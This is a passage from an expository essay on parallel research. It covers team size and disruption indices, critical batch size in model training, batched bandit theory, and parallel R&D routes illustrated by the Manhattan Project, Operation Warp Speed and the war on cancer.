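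Later work casts serious doubt on the index. Suppose 30 later papers cite only a given paper, 10 cite both the paper and its references, and 60 cite only the references. D is then 0.2. If the paper had also cited a few well-known works, 10 of the 30 papers might have counted as citing both, and the number citing only the references might have grown to 160. D would then be zero, although the paper's contribution would be the same.

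Larger teams cite more references, so the disruption index is biased against them. Reference lists and teams have also grown over the decades. After adjusting for such changes, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) finds that disruption rises very slightly with team size, by 0.09 standard deviations between 2 and 25 authors. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) describes the debate as unsettled.

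In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were about as long as those of solo authors. The relation between team size and disruption then reversed, and larger teams scored as more disruptive. Huang and Xie also developed a new index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. This index identified Nobel Prize-winning papers and other recognized breakthroughs better than the old one, and it rose with team size in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s.

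This largely undermines the original finding for scientific papers. It is weaker evidence that large teams are more disruptive, since prize committees may favor the kinds of work large teams do. Huang and Xie also did not study patents or software.

Neither index shows how to get the most from a fixed number of researchers, because both compare papers without accounting for the work that went into them. Wu and colleagues found that ten-person teams were 50% more likely than solo authors to write a highly cited paper. At that rate, ten people who each wrote a paper alone would still produce, on average, more than six times as many highly cited papers as they would by writing one together. But a solo author may spend a year on a paper, while each member of a large team may spend only a few weeks, so this comparison doesn't show whether people are more productive alone or in a team.

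### Hard problems attract large teams

None of these studies assigned people to teams at random, so differences between large and small teams may come from the problems they work on. Suppose people work equally well in teams of any size, but managers give hard problems to teams ten times as large as those given easy ones, and hard problems yield half as much code per person. Output per person would then scale as team size to the power −0.30, within the range that Gote and colleagues observed, even though splitting up the large teams would not increase output.

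The bias can also go the other way. Successful open-source projects attract contributors, which can make large teams look productive when the success came first. Following one project over time removes permanent differences between projects, but its code also grows and changes as it ages. Comparing papers by the same scientist has a similar weakness, because scientists may choose large teams for their most demanding work.

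These studies therefore show how team size and output are correlated, but they cannot be used to predict what would happen if a laboratory doubled a particular team. Trammell's proposed experiment with AI agents would avoid this problem, because groups of every size would work on the same task.

### AI and the size of research teams

AI could make human research teams either larger or smaller. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, models a laboratory with one leader, who supplies judgment, and other members, who carry out the work. AI takes over some of the members' tasks, but it also makes research cheaper, so the laboratory does more of it.

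In one version of the model, AI does a task for a tenth of what a person costs and can eventually do every task except the leader's. When AI does half of the tasks, the laboratory does about 4.5 times as much work and employs 2.2 times as many members. Employment peaks at 6.5 times its original level when AI does 93% of the tasks, then falls towards zero.

At that peak the laboratory does 88 times as much work but produces only about 15 times as much research, because one leader has to divide their attention among all the projects. Fourie assumes the rate at which these returns diminish rather than estimating it from data. Fourie also assumes that the leader's judgment stays fixed, so the model does not describe a laboratory where AI also takes over the leader's job.

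Data up to the end of 2025 show no detectable effect of AI on team size. Fourie followed 2,279 lead researchers through 36,186 preprints and compared those whose work AI could do more easily with those who depended more on physical experiments. The comparison is a weak test of the model because research teams had barely begun to use AI agents by then. In a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in early 2026, only 20% used coding agents regularly, and most of the increase in use had come since late December 2025.

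Future studies will also have to decide what counts as a team. Gut and Goldman point out that bots and AI agents now make some of the commits in software projects. A record that lists one developer may therefore describe the work of one person alone or of one person directing a hundred agents.

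## Rounds of experiments and the critical batch size

A laboratory that cannot shorten its experiments can still run more of them at once. A round is a set of experiments that start together. Larger rounds mean fewer waits for results, but researchers have to choose every experiment in a round without knowing how the others turn out. Nobody has measured how large a round can usefully be for research in general, but AI researchers have measured something similar in the training of neural networks, where each adjustment of the parameters is a small round.

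### Steps and batches

Training reduces a model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. The gradient lists how quickly the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. A gradient step moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The next step requires a new gradient, because the gradient depends on the parameters' current values.

The exact gradient is an average over all the training data, which would take too long to compute at every step. Training programs therefore average over a random sample, called a batch. The variance of this estimate is inversely proportional to the batch size, so the typical error with 10,000 examples is a tenth of the error with 100. Many chips can process a batch's examples at the same time, but the steps have to happen in order, so larger batches save time only if the more accurate gradients reduce the number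 of steps.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, proposed a law for the number of steps S and examples E that a model needs to reach a given loss:

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

The number of steps needed for training approaches its minimum, S_min, as batches grow, and the number of examples needed approaches its minimum, E_min, as batches shrink. The critical batch size is B_crit = E_min/S_min.

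If every batch contains B examples, E equals B·S. Substituting this into the law and solving for S and E gives

S = S_min(1 + B_crit/B)

E = E_min(1 + B/B_crit)

| Batch size / critical size | Steps / fewest possible | Examples / fewest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

Increasing the batch from the critical size to ten times that size cuts the number of steps by 45% but takes 5.5 times as much computation. The equation for steps can also be written as S = S_min + E_min/B. Like Brent's limit for a group of workers, this is the sum of an indivisible critical path and work that can be divided.

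### The gradient noise scale

McCandlish and colleagues also derived a way to predict the critical size. Let G be the true gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the gradients from single examples, which measures how much the examples disagree. For a step of size ε, the expected change in the loss is approximately

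−ε|G|² + ½ε²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is the gain from moving in the right direction. The second is the cost of overshooting, and the part of it that comes from noise shrinks as the batch grows. With the best choice of ε, the improvement from one step is

largest possible improvement / (1 + B_noise/B), with B_noise = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG)

B_noise is the gradient noise scale. If every step achieves only 1/(1 + B_noise/B) of the largest possible improvement, training needs 1 + B_noise/B times as many steps, which is the law's equation for S with B_noise in place of B_crit.

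Computing H for a large model takes a lot of computation, but if the loss curves equally in every direction, H cancels out. The noise scale is then tr(Σ)/|G|², the total variance of the single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient. If this ratio is 1,000, a batch of 1,000 examples gives half the possible improvement per step, and a batch of 10,000 gives 91%.

The critical batch sizes that McCandlish and colleagues reported ranged from 20 for a small image model to more than 10 million for a system that played the video game Dota 2. The simplified noise scale usually predicted them to within an order of magnitude. The critical size typically grew tenfold or more during training, because the true gradient shrinks as the model improves while the noise stays roughly the same. Google Research's *Measuring the Limits of Data Parallel Training for Neural Networks*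 (2019) describes more than 100,000 trained models. Doubling the batch size at first halved the number of training steps needed, then helped less and less, and finally stopped helping.

### How researchers measure the critical size now

Recent studies mostly measure the critical size directly. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters with different batch sizes and counted the steps each run needed to reach a target loss. They defined the critical size as the largest batch that needs at most 20% more data than the most efficient one. Under the 2018 law, that batch is about a fifth of the critical size by the older definition, so values from different studies are not directly comparable.

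Zhang and colleagues found that the critical size depends mainly on the amount of training data. Their fitted formula implies that, for a fixed amount of data, a model 14 times as large has a critical size only 26% larger. For a fixed model, the critical size grew roughly as the amount of data to the power 0.47. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found almost the same exponent, 0.46, with a different network design, dataset and training schedule. A run with 100 times as much data can therefore use batches about nine times as large, so it needs only about 11 times as many steps in a row.

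Later work gives less support to the noise scale. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) saved copies of two language models at various points in training and continued training each copy with several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They defined the critical size as the largest batch that did not noticeably worsen the loss. During training, it rose quickly from near zero and then levelled off at about 17 million tokens. The noise scale was too low an estimate of it by several orders of magnitude. The noise scale's derivation assumes plain gradient steps, whereas developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter. Merrill and colleagues also trained a model with small batches at first and larger ones later, and reached a slightly better loss with 43% fewer steps.

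In practice, very small batches do worse than somewhat larger ones, although the law implies that a batch of one example always makes the best use of data. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, fitted a formula with separate terms for batch size and number of steps. The formula implies a best batch of about 300,000 tokens for a run on 10 billion tokens and about 1.1 million for a run on 100 billion. Batches within a roughly fourfold range around the best size waste at most 5% of the computation.

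The law can also fail when the step size stays constant for most of training, as it now does for many large models. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found that small batches then need less data than large ones to reach a high loss, but more to reach a low one. Below a certain batch size, a model never reaches the target loss, probably because noisy steps of constant size keep moving the parameters away from good values.

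The useful batch size also depends partly on the training rule. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, tuned five rules separately at each batch size. A rule called SOAP was best for batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens, but at 2 million it fell to third and one called Shampoo was best. A better rule can therefore raise the useful batch size, and one that did would be an example of what Trammell calls parallelization technology.

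Dang and colleagues also made batches 16 times as large partway through a run, which worsened the loss. They then kept the small-batch updates in only the 768 directions, out of about 85 million, where the loss curves most sharply. This removed 35% to 59.5% of the damage over the next 8% of training, so much of the benefit of frequent feedback came from a tiny fraction of the directions.

### From examples to experiments

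We can apply the law to research by treating experiments as examples and rounds as steps. Suppose a project needs at least 20 rounds and at least 1,000 experiments. The critical round size is then 50 experiments. With rounds of that size, the project takes 40 rounds and 2,000 experiments. With rounds of 500, it takes 22 rounds and 11,000 experiments. If every round lasts a day, the larger rounds save 18 days but require 9,000 more experiments.

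Like Amdahl's law, this law implies that λ falls as the number of experiments per round grows. Running 1% more experiments per round speeds up the project by B_crit/(B + B_crit) percent, so λ is 0.91 at a tenth of the critical size, 0.5 at the critical size and 0.09 at ten times the critical size.

Nobody has fitted these curves to a real research project, but one trial suggests that rounds of about a dozen experiments can be well below the critical size. SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on many machines, gave an AI agent 16 chips for Karpathy's AutoResearch task. The agent ran about 910 experiments in eight hours, often in rounds of 10 to 13. In one round it tried six model widths and immediately saw the trend in the scores. SkyPilot reports that the agent ran about nine times as many experiments per hour as it would have with one chip, and reached the same loss nine times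 faster. If so, running experiments together wasted almost no work. However, this is a single comparison by a company that benefits from the result.

The analogy works best for repeated measurements. If a change improves a model's score by as much as the typical random variation between runs, a few repetitions are enough to detect it. If the improvement is a tenth as large, detecting it takes about 100 times as many runs, which can all be done at once. As a field matures and improvements get smaller, researchers can usefully run more repetitions in each round, just as the critical batch size grows during training.

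The batch-size analogy works less well for experiments that test different ideas. The examples in a batch are random draws, and all of them help to estimate the same gradient. Researchers choose their experiments, so a round can be more useful than a random sample if they spread it over different questions, or less useful if they all test the same fashionable idea. Experiments also differ enormously in how much researchers can learn from them. One surprising result can make the other 9,999 experiments in a round irrelevant, while one example barely changes the average of a batch that size.

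### Searching in a few rounds

The mathematics of batched search does allow for chosen experiments. Its standard problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, in which a decision maker divides T trials among K options with unknown average payoffs. The regret is the total payoff lost compared with always choosing the best option. In *Batched bandit problems*, Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015) studied the problem with two options and a small number of rounds, with clinical trials in mind.

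Suppose doctors have two drugs and T = 1,000,000 patients. If they must assign all the patients at once, they may give the worse drug to half of them. With two rounds, they can test both drugs on t patients and then give everyone else the one that did better. The test loses at most about t successful treatments. The doctors can still miss a difference in success rates of about 1/√t, which would lose about T/√t successful treatments among the remaining patients. The two losses are equal when t = T^(2/3), or 10,000 patients.

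With M rounds, the worst-case regret is of order T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))), leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Rounds | Exponent of T | Regret for a million trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 16/31 | 1,250 |
| One per trial | 1/2 | 1,000 |

The rounds have to grow quickly. With three rounds, the doctors look at the results after about 2,700 patients and again after about 139,000. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extends the result to any number of options, K, which multiplies the regret by √K. It also proves that on the order of log log T rounds are necessary and sufficient for near-optimal worst-case results. This number grows so slowly that going from a million trials to a trillion requires only one more round.

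More rounds help when some options are clearly worse than the best. Someone who sees every result immediately can then drop the bad options early, and the regret grows only with log T, where T is the number of trials. According to *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019), rounds proportional in number to log T are enough to match this within a constant factor. For a million trials, log T is about 14. Kalkanlı and Özgür (2021), in *Batched Thompson Sampling*, achieved similar results without knowing the number of trials in advance.

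Regret is a poor measure of success in research, because a failed experiment uses up only time and equipment, and what matters is the best method at the end. When only the final choice counts, *Optimal Batched Best Arm Identification* (2023) shows that an average of three rounds is enough to find the best option with the fewest possible trials, in the limit where the permitted chance of error approaches zero.

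Too few rounds can still limit the speedup from working in parallel. Hillel, Koren and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, considered k players who search together for a nearly best option. If they can share their results only once, they are √k times as fast as one player, and in general no method does better. A hundred players are then ten times as fast, as they would be with a λ of 0.5. To be a hundred times as fast, they need a number of exchanges that grows with log(1/ε), where ε is how far their final choice may be from the best.

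### Where research differs from a bandit problem

All these theorems assume that the complete list of options exists at the start. Researchers get many of their ideas from the results of earlier experiments, so they can't test those ideas in the first round, however large it is. This is the most serious difference between the theorems and research, and it means that research needs more rounds than the theorems suggest.

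The theorems also assume that each option's average payoff stays the same, but in research, a change that helps today's model may do nothing for next month's. The worst-case guarantee is useful only if there are many more trials than options, because the regret with unlimited rounds is of order √(KT), which equals T when a laboratory has as many ideas as experiments. The basic theory treats options as unrelated, but researchers have an advantage here because they also learn about similar sizes when they test one model size.

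Other search problems need many rounds however large each round is. *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (Balkanski and Singer, 2018) shows this for finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function with sharp corners in n dimensions. In the worst case, a method needs roughly n^(1/3) rounds before asking many questions at once is any better than asking one at a time. In a million dimensions, that is about 100 rounds. *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (2018) gives similar limits for searches that measure distance in other ways. The best place to look next depends on the answers to earlier questions, so the questions in a large first round are mostly about the wrong places.

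Research contains both kinds of search. Choosing among 50 known settings for a training rule is close to a bandit problem, and a few rounds should be enough. Inventing the rule is different because each result can suggest options nobody had thought of. The agents at Meta that tested 1,097 changes in 131 rounds could probably have used far fewer rounds if they had known all the changes at the start. The number of rounds they needed depends on how many of the later changes they thought of only after seeing earlier results.

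## Pursuing several routes at once: theory and crash programmes

Researchers often know several possible routes to a solution but not which of them will work. A laboratory can then try them all at once. This doesn't shorten any single route, but it saves the time the laboratory would otherwise spend on routes that fail before it tries one that works.

Suppose there are five routes, each with an independent 20% chance of working. Each costs one unit of money and takes one period to try. The chance that all five fail is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one works is about 67%. Trying all five at once costs five units and takes one period.

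A laboratory that tries them in turn and stops at the first success has the same 67% chance. It needs the second route only 80% of the time, the third only 64% of the time, and so on, so

expected cost = 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4 units

The search can take up to five periods, and successful searches take 2.6 on average. Five teams are therefore about 2.6 times as fast as one, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.58.

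Trying all the routes at once costs 1.6 units more than trying them in turn. In the 67% of cases where there is a solution, trying them in turn delays it by about 1.6 periods on average. The extra spending is therefore worthwhile if a solution is worth more than about 1.6 units per period.

As a compromise, the laboratory can try two routes first and the other three only if both fail. This costs 3.9 units on average, which achieves about two thirds of the possible saving, and it never takes more than two periods.

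### Backing several designs, then dropping most of them

Richard Nelson was an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), he argued that it may be most efficient to run parallel projects in the early, cheaper stages of development. The case for this is clearest when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the finished system.

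Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, goes through the example from Nelson's 1961 article on the subject. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. With probability 40% it turns out to be a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it is a poor design, which also works in the end but needs $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force builds several prototypes at once, finishes one good design if there is one, and drops the rest. With k prototypes, the chance that all of them are poor is 0.6^k, so in millions of dollars and in months

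expected cost = 10k + 50 + 50 · 0.6^k

expected time = 40 + 30 · 0.6^k

| Prototypes | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost plus $1 million per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| 5 | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |

Developing two prototypes is both faster and cheaper than developing one, because with a second the Air Force can often avoid finishing a poor design. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best. Adding a fifth saves only a month and a half.

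Scherer objects that Nelson left out building prototypes one after another. If the Air Force builds up to three in turn and stops at the first good one, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, less than any of the parallel plans, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Compared with building two prototypes at once, this saves $7.6 million and takes 15 months longer, so it is the better choice if finishing a month sooner is worth less than about $500,000.

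### Which route to try first

A laboratory that can afford only one route at a time has to choose an order. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, found the best order for a search among closed boxes. Opening a box costs c and reveals a reward x, and the searcher finally keeps the best reward found. Each box gets a number z, its reservation price. If there is no delay, z is the value that solves

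c = expected value of max(x − z, 0)

Each box has a reservation price, z. A searcher who already holds a reward of z gains nothing on average by opening that box. The rule is to open the box with the highest reservation price first and to stop when the best reward found exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

The rule can favor a long shot. In Weitzman's example, a company is looking for a cheaper production process and would use only one. The alpha process costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. The omega process costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 20% and nothing otherwise. At 10% interest per period, developing alpha alone is worth 55.5 and developing omega alone only 19.7.

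Yet the company should develop omega first. With the delays and interest included, omega's reservation price is about 58 and alpha's is about 56. The company can stop if omega succeeds and can still develop alpha if it fails. Starting with omega is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. A box's bad outcomes do not affect its place in the order, because the searcher can always go on to another box.

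If all the routes lead to the same result, the first one to try is the one with the highest chance of success per dollar. A route with a 10% chance of success that costs $1 million comes before one with a 30% chance that costs $5 million.

Weitzman lists parallel search among the model's omissions. The model also leaves out the possibility that opening one box changes what the searcher expects to find in another.

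### How many to test at once

Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, allow a designer to test several candidates in the same round. Exactly one of N candidates is right, and a test shows for certain whether a candidate is the right one. Let c be the cost of a test and d the cost of waiting for one round of results. The designer should test the likeliest candidates first, and the best number of rounds to plan is

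√(1/4 + 2Nc/d) − 1/2

rounded down, with a minimum of one and a maximum of N.

Suppose there are 100 equally likely candidates, a test costs 1 and a round of waiting costs 10. The formula gives four rounds, and the best plan tests 40 candidates, then 30, 20 and 10. Its expected total cost is 85, compared with 110 for testing all the candidates at once and about 556 for testing them one at a time.

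Better testing technology can favour either more parallel or more sequential testing. If the cost of a test falls from 1 to 0.1, it is best to test all 100 at once. If tests instead become faster, reducing the cost of waiting for each round from 10 to 1, the best plan has 13 rounds. A laboratory whose experiments become ten times quicker may therefore want to run fewer of them at once, because it has time to learn from each result.

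The effect of unreliable tests is less clear. In a 1999 draft, Loch and colleagues concluded that such tests favor parallel work, because each result is less informative and a designer who tests in sequence needs more rounds to become confident. In the published version, they concluded the opposite.

The model also shows why it helps to divide a design into independent parts. Loch and colleagues repeat an example Herbert Simon used of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. If the safe opens only when all the dials are right, a burglar has to try about half of the 100^10 combinations. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar needs 500 tries on average, and ten burglars could work on separate dials.

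### Mixing parallel and sequential work

In both the safe model and the testing model, every failure makes the remaining candidates more likely to be right. Scherer studied routes that succeed or fail independently, so one failure doesn't change the others' chances. In a 1966 example, each project had a 5% chance of success, and the planner wanted a 95% chance of at least one success within six periods. The cheapest schedule was to run 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 projects in successive periods. It starts small because an early success makes the later projects unnecessary.

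On average, this schedule runs only 23 of its 60 projects. Running ten projects in every period would take about 24, so the exact schedule hardly matters. Starting all 60 at once would cost more than twice as much.

Scherer's 2011 calculations also let the planner choose how many trials to run. Each trial costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and a success brings $25,000 a year until year 25. The table shows the most profitable plans, each with the same number of trials every year.

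| Years of trials | Trials planned | Trials run on average | Chance of success | Average length (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 108 | 66% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 174 | 123 | 83% | 1.42 |
| 3 | 222 | 126 | 89% | 1.70 |
| 4 | 264 | 127 | 93% | 1.92 |

Spreading the trials over two years is much more profitable than running them all in one, but a third or fourth year adds little, so a single pause to look at results brings most of the benefit of working in sequence. Scherer assumes that researchers learn nothing from failed trials. The case for pausing is stronger if they do learn, and the case for parallel work is stronger if teams working at the same time help each other.

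### When parallel routes pay

All these models favor parallel routes when time is valuable and trials are cheap. They also favor them when each route is uncertain, since a backup for a route that is 95% likely to work will rarely be needed.

The routes must also be able to fail separately. Suppose the five routes in the first example all rely on the same scientific assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each route has a 40% chance of working, and if it is false, none will work. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls from 67% to 46%. Adding more routes could never raise that chance above 50%.

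General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, told researchers in the early 1960s that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. This can be true of a very slow project, which has to pay for staff and buildings for longer. It is less plausible for a project that already runs at full speed and can go faster only by pursuing more routes at once.

### The Manhattan Project

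The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the best-known case of parallel research. A bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.72% of natural uranium and is extremely hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium is easier to separate, but it has to be made in a nuclear reactor, and in 1942 scientists knew almost nothing about plutonium. The two materials were good backups for each other because the main difficulties in producing them were different.

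In the spring of 1942, the project's leaders were considering five methods. Three separated uranium by gaseous diffusion, electromagnets or centrifuges, and two made plutonium in reactors that used graphite or heavy water. According to Scherer, the leaders expected each method to cost about $100 million, and the ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. James Conant, one of the leaders, warned that if the project dropped some methods, it might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

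The table gives spending to the end of 1945, in dollars of the time, from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. It leaves out costs shared by the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

| Method | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion (K-25 plant, Oak Ridge) | $512 million | worked late, as a middle stage |
| Electromagnetic separation (Y-12 plant, Oak Ridge) | $478 million | worked as the final stage |
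| Thermal diffusion (S-50 plant, Oak Ridge) | $16 million | added in 1944, worked as a first stage |
| Plutonium production (Hanford) | $390 million | worked |
| Heavy water | $27 million | not needed for the bombs |
| Centrifuges | not listed separately | cancelled in November 1942 |

The whole project cost $1.89 billion. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for only 4% of this.

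The leaders of the Manhattan Project feared that Germany would build a bomb first, so they skipped the pilot stage and built full-size factories for several methods at once, starting before the research was finished. Nelson's advice, by contrast, is to test the routes cheaply and then drop most of them. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, describes how General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, asked physicists how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need. They said their estimate was right to within a factor of ten, which Groves compared to catering for somewhere between ten and a thousand guests.

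By the summer of 1944, there were problems with both uranium and plutonium. None of the methods was enriching uranium enough. Los Alamos had designed a gun that would fire one piece of bomb material into another, and hoped to use it for plutonium too. But in April it received the first plutonium made in a reactor. Atoms in this plutonium split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples from a particle accelerator, so a plutonium gun would have fizzled before the pieces came together. No number of theorists could have discovered this earlier, because the measurement needed plutonium that only a working reactor could supply.

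The project recovered by changing how it used its routes:

- Groves added thermal diffusion, which the project had earlier rejected, and ordered the builders to copy a small Navy plant 21 times in 90 days.
- The plants at Oak Ridge stopped competing. Thermal diffusion enriched the uranium slightly, gaseous diffusion enriched it further, and electromagnetic separation finished the job.
- Los Alamos moved most of its staff from the gun to implosion, a backup design in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides.

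Lenfle argues that Nelson and later writers treated parallel routes only as competitors from which a manager eventually picks a winner. At the Manhattan Project, managers also combined routes, added new ones, and moved people between them. Lenfle thinks that combining the separation methods very probably saved the uranium bomb.

This is a useful correction, but the combination depended on favorable conditions. All three plants produced the same substance at different levels of enrichment, so one plant could use another's output without redesign. Two rival engine designs would rarely fit together like this. The project also needed leaders who knew about all the routes, and it had almost unlimited money. *When Project Management Meets Design Theory* (Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil, 2016) contrasts the project with Polaris, the US Navy's programme for a submarine-launched missile, which concentrated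 on controlling the design process instead of exploring different solutions at the same time.

Pursuing uranium and plutonium in parallel did not give the Manhattan Project its first bomb any sooner. The plutonium bomb was ready for its test on July 16, 1945, and the US dropped the uranium bomb on August 6. The three uranium plants cost about $1 billion, and if their staff had worked on plutonium instead, the first bomb might have been ready earlier. The plants were insurance against the failure of plutonium, which looked quite possible in the summer of 1944.

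### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines, began in May 2020 and aimed to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) that the government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020 to developing, making and distributing vaccines.

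The government planned to support four types of vaccine and ended up with three, each with two candidates. The table shows how far they had got by the end of January 2021.

| Type | Candidates | Status |
|---|---|---|
| mRNA, which carries instructions for making a viral protein | Pfizer/BioNTech, Moderna | both authorized for emergency use in December 2020 |
| Harmless virus carrying a gene for the protein | Janssen, AstraZeneca | both in large trials |
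| The protein itself | Novavax, Sanofi/GSK | Novavax in a large trial, Sanofi/GSK not yet |

Both authorized vaccines were about 95% effective in their trials. A later GAO summary lists three authorized vaccines. Production was slower, with 63.7 million doses released by the end of January.

This is good evidence for backing different types. No licensed vaccine had used mRNA before, whereas companies had used the protein method for years, for example against hepatitis B. A government that had backed only the proven method would have had no vaccine in December. Time was also extremely valuable, and the $13 billion was less than 1% of the $2 trillion that Congress approved in a single relief law in March 2020.

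But most of the speed probably did not come from having six candidates. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2020) notes that developing a vaccine can take ten years or longer, and six ordinary ten-year projects would still take about ten years. The companies were faster because they shortened or overlapped the steps within each project. GAO describes several ways in which they did this:

- They began large-scale manufacturing during the trials, and would have had to throw the doses away if a vaccine had failed.
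- They ran some animal studies at the same time as human trials, or relied on earlier studies of vaccines of the same type.
- They started the large final trials before the small early ones had finished.
- One company reviewed its data for three weeks before moving to the final trial, instead of the usual six months.

Vaccine companies normally avoid this kind of overlap because each stage shows whether the next, more expensive one is worth paying for. Overlapping the stages gives up that information to save time, just as trying five routes at once does.

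Every company still collected safety and immune-response data from a small group before giving the vaccine to thousands of people. The two doses had to be three or four weeks apart, and the authorizations relied on a median of two months of follow-up after the second dose, so these two waits together took about three months. A larger trial can detect a difference in infections sooner, but it cannot shorten either wait.

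The companies also knew from the start which viral protein to target, and all six had experience with their type of vaccine. Janssen, for example, had already used its method for an Ebola vaccine. The roughly seven months from the programme's announcement to the first authorization therefore do not include the years of earlier research that the programme relied on.

### The campaign against cancer

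A large programme can make slow progress even with plenty of money and many routes to pursue. In December 1971, President Richard Nixon signed the National Cancer Act, which began what people later called the war on cancer. The National Cancer Institute's budget more than tripled within five years, before adjusting for inflation, and some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976.

Treatments for some cancers, including childhood leukaemia, improved greatly, but the overall age-adjusted US death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991. In 1986 John Bailar and Elaine Smith concluded in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the country was losing the war against cancer.

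Death rates are a crude measure of research, because they partly reflected how much people had smoked decades earlier and because better treatments take years to reach patients. Nobody can know what would have happened with less money, either. Still, the results came much more slowly than the campaign's supporters had expected.

One likely reason is that researchers in 1971 did not yet have a list of promising routes. Cancer is many diseases, and nobody knew which genes caused most of them. The drug imatinib shows how long the chain of steps could be. In 1960 researchers noticed an unusually small chromosome in patients with one type of leukaemia. In 1973 Janet Rowley showed that two chromosomes had exchanged pieces. In the 1980s researchers found that the exchange creates an abnormal gene. The US approved imatinib, which blocks the protein made by that gene, in 2001.

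More laboratories might have shortened some of these steps, but they could not have tested drugs against the protein in 1971, because nobody knew it existed. The Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed both began after scientists had learned what to build. Pursuing several routes at once is much less useful before that point, when researchers still have to identify the routes.

### Remembering the successes

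Writers on parallel research mostly use famous successes as examples. Lenfle chose the Manhattan Project partly because earlier writers had used it to show the power of the parallel approach. Scherer acknowledges that there is no systematic evidence on how widely organizations use parallel routes but thinks the best-known cases are probably not atypical, which is hard to check without a record of the failures.

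Suppose 20 programmes each back one route and another 20 each back five. Every route has a 10% chance of working, independently of the others. On average, two programmes in the first group succeed and about eight in the second, so 59% of the parallel programmes fail. A historian who studied only the ten successes would find that eight had used parallel routes and might wrongly conclude that the method is very reliable.

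The historian would be right that backing more routes raises the chance of success, but would miss that it also takes more routes per successful programme. The single-route programmes fund ten routes for each programme that succeeds, and the parallel ones fund about twelve, because some of them succeed with several routes when one would have been enough.

Famous cases also tend to be ones that had ample money and a problem that turned out to be solvable. A fairer test would list programmes as funders announced them, record how many routes each one backed, and follow every programme to its end, including those quietly cancelled.

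## Picking the best of many attempts: drug screening and contests

Parallel attempts often succeed to different degrees, so a laboratory can use best-of-n selection, which means making n independent attempts and keeping the one that scores highest. This is one of the easiest ways to use a large group because nobody has to wait for anyone else's result. For example, a laboratory could train 1,000 versions of a model at once and keep the most accurate one.

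The benefit depends on how much the attempts vary in quality, and especially on how common exceptional attempts are. The table shows how many standard deviations the best attempt lies above the average one for three distributions of quality.

| Attempts | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 13.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 8.8 | 32.0 |

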